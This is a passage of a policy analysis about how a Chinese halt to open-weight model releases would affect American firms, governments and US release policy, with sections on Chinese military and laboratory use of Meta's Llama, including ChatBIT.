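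Airbnb was one of three companies the committees studied in detail. When the inquiry began, Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Airbnb had built a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive called "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight models gave it "full flexibility".

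Anysphere makes the coding tool Cursor. In March it released its own model, Composer 2, and claimed performance close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor could use the Grok models developed by SpaceX, which bought it in August, but few other companies have such an option.

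The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that, as a precaution, the company treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and uses cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered the files.

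Closure would probably affect the three companies differently. Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen models for customer service, because guests ask much the same questions every year. DoorDash already runs several model families and could drop any one of them. A company in Anysphere's position would suffer soonest, because its customers compare its coding model with the newest hosted ones. The committees approached these companies because they used Chinese models, so these cases aren't evidence of how common such use is.

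The committees used data from OpenRouter. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that its American customers requested went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If "most" means anything over half, Chinese models received between roughly 30% and 60% of all the tokens these customers requested. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they exclude self-hosted copies. But the data also exclude direct purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

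The committees called cost a "major part" of Chinese models' appeal and found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. They did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open model itself, so the figure reflects the low price of hosted access rather than the value of having the weights.

Replacing a model that has been adapted and built into other products can also take months. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. A company whose supplier's software contains a Chinese model might not know that the model had lost its source of updates.

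### Governments that build on someone else's model

Governments outside the United States and China are among the users who would lose most if Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their approach: 17 start from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model and four do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights someone else published. These figures don't separate Chinese base models from American or French ones, so they measure dependence on open weights in general.

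Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) attributes the appeal of downloadable models to worries about sovereignty. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* cautions Europeans that adopting Chinese weights uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

A ministry that switched to American weights would still be dependent, because it would need an American company to release the next model and the US government to allow it. That dependence is part of the appeal of the argument that American open weights should fill the gap left by Chinese developers. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more adopters. If Chinese developers withdrew, an American model could gain those adopters and start a similar loop.

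### Federal support, mostly without money

The US government endorsed open models more than a year before Beijing proposed its rules. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It noted that many organisations hold sensitive data that they cannot send to a closed model's vendor. It called for leading open models "founded on American values", but left each developer to decide whether to publish.

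Most of its proposals concerned access to computing power. Start-ups that need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts, so the White House wanted spot and forward markets for computing, which MeriTalk says it modelled on commodity markets. Companies could buy time when they needed it or fix a price in advance. The plan also proposed expanding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, models and data from agencies and companies. Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* adds that a Commerce Department agency was to hold meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

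None of this pays anyone to train a competitive open model. Interconnects' *The White House’s Plan for Open Models* welcomed the plan's direction when the plan came out, but noted that the executive branch has few ways to hand out money on its own and that much of the plan's effect would therefore come from signalling to Congress and industry.

The signals since then have been mixed. At an international meeting in 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, linked open-weight AI to sovereignty, privacy and customisation. When he summarised the plan for Congress in January 2026, his three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by July the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. That month, in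 a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee published, the two House chairmen called for both scrutiny of companies' reliance on Chinese models and more competitive American open-weight alternatives.

Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) shows that the plan had done little for open models by 27 August. It describes no federal programme to train an open model or pay for one. NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors. The government had not created the planned computing market, but Nvidia and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements to finance computing capacity privately. A separate group of American companies, also led by Nvidia, had formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its programme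 to export American AI, but had not publicly named any priority packages.

A modest bill, H.R. 10152, was introduced on 27 August (PolicySoup, 2026) and passed a House subcommittee five days later. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, it would have the Commerce Department support American open models by identifying barriers to their use and coordinating with companies. Removing barriers would help good models spread but wouldn't create them.

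### The national initiative

The House committees' main proposal goes further. They recommend a national open-weight initiative with four parts:

- public computing power for qualified American developers;
- shared facilities for testing and evaluation;
- lawful access to American frontier models for training;
- "anchor demand" from federal procurement, meaning that the government commits to buying the results.

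The committees also suggest a contest modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their other recommendations would support the fourth part by excluding Chinese competitors. In October the government made public an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, and the committees want to ban all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work.

The third part amounts to a legal version of the distillation that American companies now accuse Chinese developers of doing without permission. Uren, who supports the initiative, expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to be furious. Legal distillation might be the quickest way to improve American open models, but it would also move some of the closed models' abilities into weights that anyone can download, so someone would have to decide which outputs to leave out.

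As of late November, the initiative was a recommendation in a committee report, and Congress would have to fund most of it. Without public money, Chinese closure might even reduce American open releases, because some American companies release open weights partly to compete with free Chinese models. Without that competition, a company that makes its money from hosted access would have less reason to release its weights. Nvidia is an exception because it sells chips.

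### Whether users need new weights at all

The strongest reply to the argument that Chinese closure would leave a gap for American open models to fill is that users already have the models they need. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would still be on users' servers after China stopped releasing weights, and a company could keep fine-tuning them on its own new data. That could be enough for Airbnb's purposes for years.

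How soon old weights become inadequate depends on how fast the frontier advances. In testimony to the House China committee, Mahmood (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A model released seven months behind the frontier would be 19 months behind a year later. The frontier recently rose by roughly a point a month on Epoch's capability index, so 19 months is about 19 points. In May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 18 points behind OpenAI's best closed model. A year into a closure, people using the last Chinese open weights would therefore be about as far behind the frontier as gpt-oss-120b users were in May 2026.

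Companies did use gpt-oss in May, so a model that far behind still has some value. No one seems to have measured how much commercial value a model loses as it ages. It presumably loses little when the task stays the same, as in sorting support tickets, and much more when a rival has a newer model. Security work is the extreme case, because a defender with a two-year-old model could face attackers who use the latest hosted one.

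Supporters of American open weights can concede that most users don't need a frontier model, only an affordable one somewhat better than the one they have. That is easier than matching OpenAI's best, but American open models had not managed it in May, when gpt-oss-120b scored 11 points below Kimi K2.6. At the frontier's pace, gaining 11 points takes about 11 months. Newer American models such as Inkling may have narrowed the gap, but newer Chinese ones have raised the score to beat. Until an American open model outperforms the last open Chinese release, it mainly helps people who cannot or will not run Chinese software. A US limit also starts to prevent harm only when American models pass that release, so the arguments for and against a limit become important at the same time.

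If hosted American models became cheap enough, they could fill some of the gap, at least for users who mainly want a low price. They wouldn't help an organisation that cannot send its data to an outside provider. Foreign customers also have reason to doubt that their access would last, because Washington cut them off from Anthropic's newest models in June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of that order, and its founder publicly regretted the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models", according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Washington could promise not to cut off access again, but a foreign ministry would have to trust that promise.

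### How both conclusions can be right

Closure makes a good American release more valuable and a dangerous one more harmful, for the same reason: comparable weights take longer to arrive from elsewhere. The earlier formula for harm prevented extends easily to cover this. If *b* is the benefit that a release brings its users each month, and *r* and *T* are the monthly harm and the delay as before, then:

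net value of publishing = (*b* − *r*) × *T*

In a hypothetical example, one model is a capable office assistant that is poor at cyberattacks, another writes working exploits, and closure lengthens the delay from 4 months to 12.

| Model | Benefit per month | Harm per month | Net value over 4 months | Net value over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 3 | 1 | +8 | +24 |
| Exploit writer | 1 | 3 | −8 | −24 |

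Chinese closure triples the stakes for both models without changing the right decision about either. The government should still want the assistant published and the exploit writer withheld, but it should care more about both decisions. People who want more American open weights and people who want limits may therefore be thinking of different models.

The formula assumes that the benefit and the harm last equally long, which needn't be true. Suppose attackers can switch to a hosted Chinese model after 6 months, while hospitals that must run a model on their own machines wait the full 12. Before closure, when both lasted 4 months, a release with a monthly benefit of 2 and a monthly harm of 3 was worth −4. After closure, it is worth 2 × 12 − 3 × 6, or +6, so a bad release becomes a good one. The opposite could happen if old weights served ordinary users well but attackers badly needed new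 ones. When benefit and harm are close, the decision therefore depends on how soon each group can find a substitute.

A policy that supports some releases and limits others needs criteria for telling them apart. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights, and that any federal review should include open models. Both positions are compatible with subsidising open weights. A model could be tested at the initiative's shared facilities before the government paid to distribute it.

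### Would a competitive model be safe enough?

The remaining disagreement is over where to set the danger threshold, and whether any model good enough to replace the Chinese ones would fall below it. The House committees' own evidence makes these questions difficult. Their foreword cites an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Yet they also want American open weights that can compete with such models.

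If the threshold is set at the level of Mythos Preview, it might rule out an American model equal to GLM-5.3 because of its cyber ability alone. The initiative could then fund only models with weaker cyber ability than GLM-5.3, and companies that wanted that ability would keep using GLM-5.3.

A threshold set relative to what people can already download would allow the release of an American model as capable as GLM-5.3, since it would add little to the harm that GLM-5.3 already makes possible. If Chinese labs stopped releasing their frontier weights, American releases could still raise that threshold step by step, as OpenAI's researchers warned.

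Developers could try to avoid the choice by publishing a strong general model with weak offensive skills, as Moonshot reportedly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This would work well for Airbnb's chatbot, which doesn't need to write exploits to answer questions about refunds. It would work less well for the customers who would miss Chinese releases most, such as coding companies and security teams, because their work requires many of the same skills as cyberattacks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes governments that promote open models for leaving most of the resulting risks unaddressed.

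## Chinese military and laboratory use of American open weights

If Washington paid for better open models, Chinese companies and the Chinese military could download them too. They have used American weights before. From 2023, Chinese researchers built chatbots, military simulations and reasoning models on Llama, Meta's open-weight family. The best known is ChatBIT, a military chatbot. The effect of a US limit on such users depends on how much they gained from the weights themselves, since they also had American papers, chips and hosted models.

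### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChatBIT in a Chinese defence technology journal in June 2024. The model was designed for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. The six researchers considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts. Three of them worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

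ChatBIT's developers used an ordinary method. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics had built on a Llama model of the same size. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can gain a few points by picking up the style of the reference answers without knowing any more about military affairs.

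*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) recounts two examples from the ChatBIT paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. ChatBIT also gave the fuller explanation of a metric for evaluating weapons. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, concludes that ChatBIT appears to be a powerful model. But small gains in word-overlap scores and two examples that ChatBIT's builders selected don't support that conclusion.

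A Reuters story by Pomfret and Pang (2024), *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, made the ChatBIT paper widely known on 1 November 2024. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The 90% figure seems to come from Vicuna's developers, who had claimed that their model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. The ChatBIT paper's abstract mentions no comparison with GPT-4.

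Reuters also named the base model as Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that February and Llama 2 in July. The paper's abstract gives the base as "LLaMA-13B", so the first version is more likely. Meta offered the first LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved, but someone leaked them about a week later. ChatBIT's builders may therefore have used leaked weights, in which case a rule against open publication would not have stopped them.

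Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized". Its terms prohibited military use, but it had few ways to enforce them once the weights were public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models. But those trillions of tokens are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning needs far less data, and Vicuna's developers had used only about 70,000 conversations. Open weights let the Chinese researchers skip the expensive pretraining stage, even if they achieved little with the model afterwards.

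Days after the story, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Fortune (2024) described the timing as slightly awkward. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, argued that national security work would help make American open-source models the global standard, and that Chinese ones would become the standard if American ones did not.

Congress passed no limit on open weights in response. The ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier to put export controls on AI models, was already before the House when Reuters published, and it expired when that Congress ended. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta's briefings of Chinese officials had led directly to Chinese military use of Llama. Meta rejected her testimony.

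No published evidence shows that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. The researchers hoped to apply it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not say whether any unit was using it. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and neither the researchers nor their institutions replied to questions.

### Other military work on Llama

Other defence researchers used Llama mainly in simulations. Cheung describes a study at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, in which Llama 2 chose the general settings for jamming an enemy radar while a separate system made rapid adjustments. The jamming strategy's score rose by about 25 to 31% in the researchers' own simulator, which is weak evidence about real aircraft. Researchers at the weapons maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

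Patent applications show wider interest but are harder to interpret. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found applications from several PLA institutions. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed a satellite-image tool that used Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. An application from the Academy of Military Science listed about a dozen models, including Gopher and Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind never released, so the inventors can't have run everything they listed. Another team at the Academy described fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface, for which it needed no American weights.

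The same institutions were already working with Chinese models. In October 2024 a NORINCO research academy applied to patent an intelligence model that would learn from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite imagery. The model would be based on ChatGLM, from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. DataExa, a defence contractor, said that the platform behind its "Tianji" military model combined ChatGLM with Llama and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, but the intelligence chatbot in DataExa's video ran on ChatGLM. Haver thinks the PLA and its suppliers have very likely used both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tools, but finds it unclear how far the PLA will adopt such tools or how well they will work.

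### What civilian laboratories took from Llama

Civilian laboratories in China used Llama more heavily, and in ways that a US limit would have affected very differently. The start-up 01.AI borrowed Llama's architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. After 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, outside developers noticed that its structure matched Llama's except for the names of two components. The company changed the names back and said it had trained the weights from scratch.

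If so, 01.AI saved some design work and could use software written for Llama, but it paid for its own pretraining. It could have copied the architecture without Meta's weights, because Meta had described the architecture in a paper and published the code. Meta had itself borrowed rotary embeddings, the technique Llama uses to track word order, from researchers at a company in Shenzhen, who introduced it in 2021.

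Fine-tuning uses more of the original developer's work. In 2023 Yiming Cui and colleagues, at a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech company iFLYTEK, added 20,000 Chinese tokens to the first LLaMA's vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text. They needed the weights, which held the results of the training Meta had paid for. They also had to do a lot of work to improve the model's Chinese, since LLaMA had been trained on little Chinese text. Cheung found that Chinese security researchers complained of the same weakness.

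DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama to add abilities it had developed itself. When it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, made by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Two were based on Llama and four on Qwen, a Chinese model family. In DeepSeek's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version solved 70.0% of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen version solved 72.6%. The Llama version did slightly better on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek therefore had a Chinese base model that did about as well as Llama at less than half the size.

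Using Llama still helped DeepSeek reach developers, because many already had software set up for Llama. But the new reasoning ability came from DeepSeek's R1, so a Chinese company had improved an American model, and anyone in the United States could download the result.

R1 itself may owe more to closed American models than to open ones. Mahmood quotes a 2025 House committee report that found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek collected the outputs of a hosted service, and limits on releasing weights would not have prevented it.

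| Case | What came from the United States | Would a limit on American weights have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama weights, probably the first version | Perhaps not, since those weights leaked |
| AVIC and NORINCO simulations | Llama 2 weights | Yes, unless a Chinese model would have served |
| Yi | A published architecture | No |
| R1's Llama versions | Llama weights | Yes, but not the Qwen versions |
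| R1 itself | Allegedly, outputs of OpenAI's hosted models | No |

Chinese developers have also had American help beyond open weights. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a letter that Nvidia documents show the chipmaker gave DeepSeek extensive technical support. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies help supply the data that Chinese developers train on. This other help makes it hard to say how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from American weights.

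### What the PLA asks for now

Since early 2025 the PLA has named DeepSeek in its public requests far more often than it named Llama in the earlier tenders known from these studies. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry by late May 2025, the earliest from February. Some documents appear more than once, so the number of separate documents is lower, but DeepSeek still appeared significantly more often than ChatGLM or Qwen. One supplier, TRS, says it has provided an intelligence model based on DeepSeek to military customers, including the PLA's National Defense University. Haver warns that such companies have reason to exaggerate.

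Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, but most of a military's purchases have nothing to do with AI, and the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive projects. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* provides a better comparison. It counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 different organisations in 2023 and 2024. A foreign developer that wanted to enforce its licence would first have to find out which of these organisations were using its model.

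In a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters confirmed from procurement notices and patents that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips, but it could not verify all the tenders Cheung had analysed.

The House committees' November 2026 report adds newer tenders. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an October 2024 notice called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel train on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

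The GLM notice helps date the change. The PLA was asking for a Chinese model only four months after the ChatBIT paper came out, and before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Open weights also make local adaptation easy, so the tenders are evidence both that the PLA prefers Chinese models and that it values having the weights.

The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If there is such a channel, the unit might get a model from Zhipu even if the public could not download it.

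The PLA is still not independent of American technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American chips, and it argues that relaxing export controls would help China develop military AI. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later article by McFaul and Bresnick based on the same continuing analysis, argues for restricting computing power. The strongest policy conclusion these researchers draw from the tenders is therefore about access to chips, which a limit on American open weights would not address.

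### Whether newer American weights matter

No case comparable to ChatBIT has been reported for gpt-oss or Nemotron, the main recent American open-weight releases, but this is limited evidence that Chinese military researchers and laboratories are not using them. The ChatBIT paper appeared 16 months after Meta released the first LLaMA, so a military project that began with gpt-oss in August 2025 and moved at the same speed would not be published until December 2026. Haver's survey of patents and tenders predates gpt-oss. Laboratories also do not have to disclose internal experiments with downloaded weights.

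Still, there are good reasons to expect less use of American open weights than in 2023. Llama filled a gap then, but Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek now offer models that work well in Chinese. Chinese users also face political pressure to choose domestic technology. Researchers at a police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work, a complaint that also applies to Llama.

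The same politics could leave some demand for foreign models. Haver points out that if PLA analysts use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology, the intelligence they produce may become less objective. An analyst who wanted to know how Washington would react to a blockade might learn more from gpt-oss than from a model trained to avoid the subject. This is speculation, but if it is right, the PLA would have a reason to keep an American model even when a Chinese one scored higher on general tests.

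In the clearest recent cases of open weights moving between China and the United States, American companies have built on Chinese models. Cursor built its coding model on Kimi, and in July 2025 Nvidia released Nemotron reasoning models that it had made by training Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese laboratory that downloaded one of those Nemotron models would largely be getting the results of Chinese work.

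### The one-way-transfer argument

Chinese closure would cut off that traffic, and this gives supporters of limits another argument:

1. While developers in both countries publish weights, each side learns from the other.
2. If Chinese developers stop and American developers continue, only the Chinese side goes on learning.
3. The United States would then be helping a rival and getting nothing in return.
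4. So the United States has more reason to limit its own releases.

The argument combines two losses, and a US limit can prevent only one of them. When Chinese developers stop releasing their weights, Americans lose access to new Chinese models, and withholding American models doesn't restore that access. A limit only stops Chinese users from getting new American weights, which it would also have done while Chinese developers were still releasing theirs.

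Suppose that Americans gain 5 units a year from Chinese weights and Chinese users gain 2 from American ones, which puts the United States 3 units ahead. If China closes, Americans gain nothing from Chinese weights, and the United States is 2 units behind. A US limit would then bring the balance to zero by denying Chinese users their 2 units, but it would have denied them the same 2 units before China closed. The limit therefore achieves no more than it did, even though the exchange has become much less favourable to the United States.

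Closure could still strengthen the case for a US limit by removing the risk of retaliation. While Chinese developers still publish their models, a limit might provoke them into withholding them, and Americans would then lose up to 5 units. Nobody knows how likely such retaliation would be, so the expected loss may have been small even before closure.

Closure could also make American weights more valuable inside China. Chinese developers learn from each other's releases, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on an architecture very similar to DeepSeek V3's. If the leading companies withhold their best models, smaller laboratories and contractors such as TRS lose their source of new Chinese weights. They could buy hosted access or negotiate with DeepSeek, but a free American model might be easier. If they came to gain more from American weights, a US limit would deny them more than it would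 today. Chinese weights that are already public would delay this effect.

### When American weights would be worth taking

The obvious objection to the argument is that Chinese developers already have better models than the ones Americans publish. In May 2026, for example, Moonshot had little reason to use gpt-oss-120b, which was well behind its own Kimi K2.6, and it is hard to see what the PLA would gain from it that it couldn't get from Kimi. As far as leading laboratories and the military are concerned, the objection holds for nearly every American open-weight model of that period.

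An American open model gives Chinese military and laboratory users a new capability once it is better than the best model they can already get, including models that Chinese companies keep private. In May 2026, that meant scoring above Kimi K2.6's 152 on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI's best closed model scored about 159. Epoch estimates that Chinese models trail the American frontier by an average of seven months. On that estimate, an American developer that published weights less than seven months behind the frontier would probably give Chinese laboratories a better model than their own. If chip controls slow Chinese training, the gap will grow, and older American models will also be better than the best Chinese ones.

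That general threshold is too high for some purposes. Cheung reports that PLA experts want small models that can run on front-line devices with little computing power. An American model matters there if it is better than Chinese models of the same size, even though a much larger model such as Kimi is stronger than both. Google's Gemma family includes models in this size class. The threshold is also lower for a model that is unusually good at one military task, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

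Open weights are also better for distillation than a hosted service, which usually returns only finished text. Someone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which gives a student model much more to learn from, and nobody can cut off their access. An American open model would be worth distilling for any skill in which it beat the Chinese student, even if it was weaker overall. It would become more valuable as American companies got better at preventing distillation of their hosted models.

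The legal distillation that the House committees proposed could therefore also help Chinese laboratories, which could download the resulting weights and learn indirectly from the frontier models that American companies are trying to stop them from copying. The benefit to the PLA would depend on which skills were distilled. It would have little use for better answers to customer service questions, but it has already asked for help with "intelligent penetration".

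Published methods can help even a laboratory whose models are already stronger than the publisher's, for example by explaining how to train a model with half the computing power. Yi shows how much a developer can take from a description and some code. If American companies withheld weights but kept publishing methods, Chinese laboratories would still benefit. A limit that also covered papers would stop this, but it would make it harder for American researchers to learn from each other.

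## What Chinese withholding is evidence of

Companies and governments withhold models for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with danger, so withholding a model does not by itself show that it is dangerous. Some people would still treat it as evidence of danger. An official in Washington who learns that Beijing has kept a new Kimi model in China might reason that the Chinese found something frightening in it, and that American models of the same strength must be just as dangerous to publish. If that were right, closure would support US limits even if it took nothing away from attackers.

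### Securitization, danger and property

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a government, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and on that basis claims the right to use measures that normal politics would not allow. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call this claim a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization only once the relevant audience accepts it. They wanted to explain how governments come to treat issues as security matters, so their definition doesn't depend on how dangerous the issue actually is.

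Other people can check a finding that a model is dangerous. If one laboratory reports that a model can carry out a simulated cyberattack, another can repeat the test, but no test could settle whether AI is a matter of national survival. A frightening test result makes a securitizing move easier, though either can happen without the other.

Governments also restrict exports of valuable industrial know-how to keep domestic producers ahead, without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake. In Chinese official language, this commercial motive is hard to separate from security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that only strict protection of intellectual property could safeguard China's core technologies and prevent major risks. Webster points out that "security" and "safety" are also generally the same word in Mandarin. A Chinese official who says that an export rule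 protects security could mean that it keeps malware from criminals or that it stops foreigners from buying a start-up.

Security can even be a reason to publish. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese ministries, banks and military units want weights they can run offline on classified data, without a provider that could cut them off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its owner could still withdraw the service.

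### Reasons to withhold a model, and what else each predicts

Suppose first that a model is dangerous and the people withholding it know this. We would then expect the restrictions to depend on the dangerous ability, regardless of the model's size or rank. We would also expect tighter limits on hosted access, because an attacker can do a lot of damage through an API, and restrictions on downloads inside China, because criminals there could misuse the model too. The developer might publish a version without the ability. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal of this kind from the Chinese scholar Huang Li, who wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could be used to find flaws in computer systems.

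A government that sees models as strategic assets would restrict the most advanced ones, whether or not they could hurt anyone, and would restrict only transfers to foreigners. It would put models on the same list as other valuable technologies and take them off when they became outdated. It would welcome sales of hosted access abroad, which earn money without the weights leaving the country.

If a company withholds weights to earn revenue, we should expect it to sell hosted access as widely as it can and publish small models as advertising. Its decisions should depend on its finances and could reverse within months. Competitors should also make different choices, because releasing weights sometimes makes more money. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company. Z.ai had kept its flagship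 closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous DeepSeek's R1 had become.

Scarce computing power can also lead a company to either publish or withhold a model. A developer with too few chips might publish a model so that other firms can serve it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, or keep it private because it needs every paying customer to cover the cost of its chips. If scarcity explains a closure, there should be waiting lists, rationing or price rises, and the developer should become more open when it gets more chips. For the Chinese state, scarcity is mostly a reason to favour openness. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, and they argue that Beijing compensates by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models.

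A government worried that Western companies will buy its best start-ups would mainly control who can invest in them, whether founders can move abroad and who can own the technology. It might also restrict the release of model weights, since a foreign company that has the weights has less need to buy the developer.

Beijing could also be imitating Washington or seeking a bargaining chip. In either case, its restrictions should closely follow American ones in timing and content. If it is bargaining, officials should also publicise the restrictions, keep wide discretion over them and relax them for friendly countries or after a deal. There is a precedent from 2020, when, according to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms to its export catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US assets.

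Several of these motives can operate at once, so the useful question is how much each contributed. For example, a company might close a model to make money while officials welcome the decision because they fear foreign buyers.

### How little closure shows by itself

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the competing explanations matter. A model counts as dangerous here if its weights would give attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere. Suppose that, before any news about closure, a new Chinese flagship has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that its developer or the government would withhold it with probability 80% if it is dangerous and 40% if it is not.

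Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 16 of those stay closed. The other 80 are not dangerous, but 32 of them stay closed anyway. That makes 48 closed models, of which 16 are dangerous:

P(dangerous | closed) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

Closure has raised the probability from 20% to 33%, so the model is still probably not dangerous. The result depends heavily on how often developers withhold harmless models. If they did so only 5% of the time, closure would raise the probability to 80%. If they did so 80% of the time, it would stay at 20%. American companies keep nearly all their best models private, including many that nobody considers dangerous, so OpenAI not publishing a model's weights is almost no evidence that the model is risky. The more Chinese companies adopt American business models, the weaker the evidence of danger their closures will provide.

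More specific observations can be much stronger evidence. Each row below starts from the 33% and adds one fact about the closed model. The two middle columns give the assumed chance of seeing that fact if the model is dangerous and if it is not.

| Further observation | If dangerous | If not dangerous | New probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators block the weights over one named ability but let equally large models through | 30% | 3% | 83% |
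| The developer offers even the hosted version only to vetted customers | 60% | 20% | 60% |
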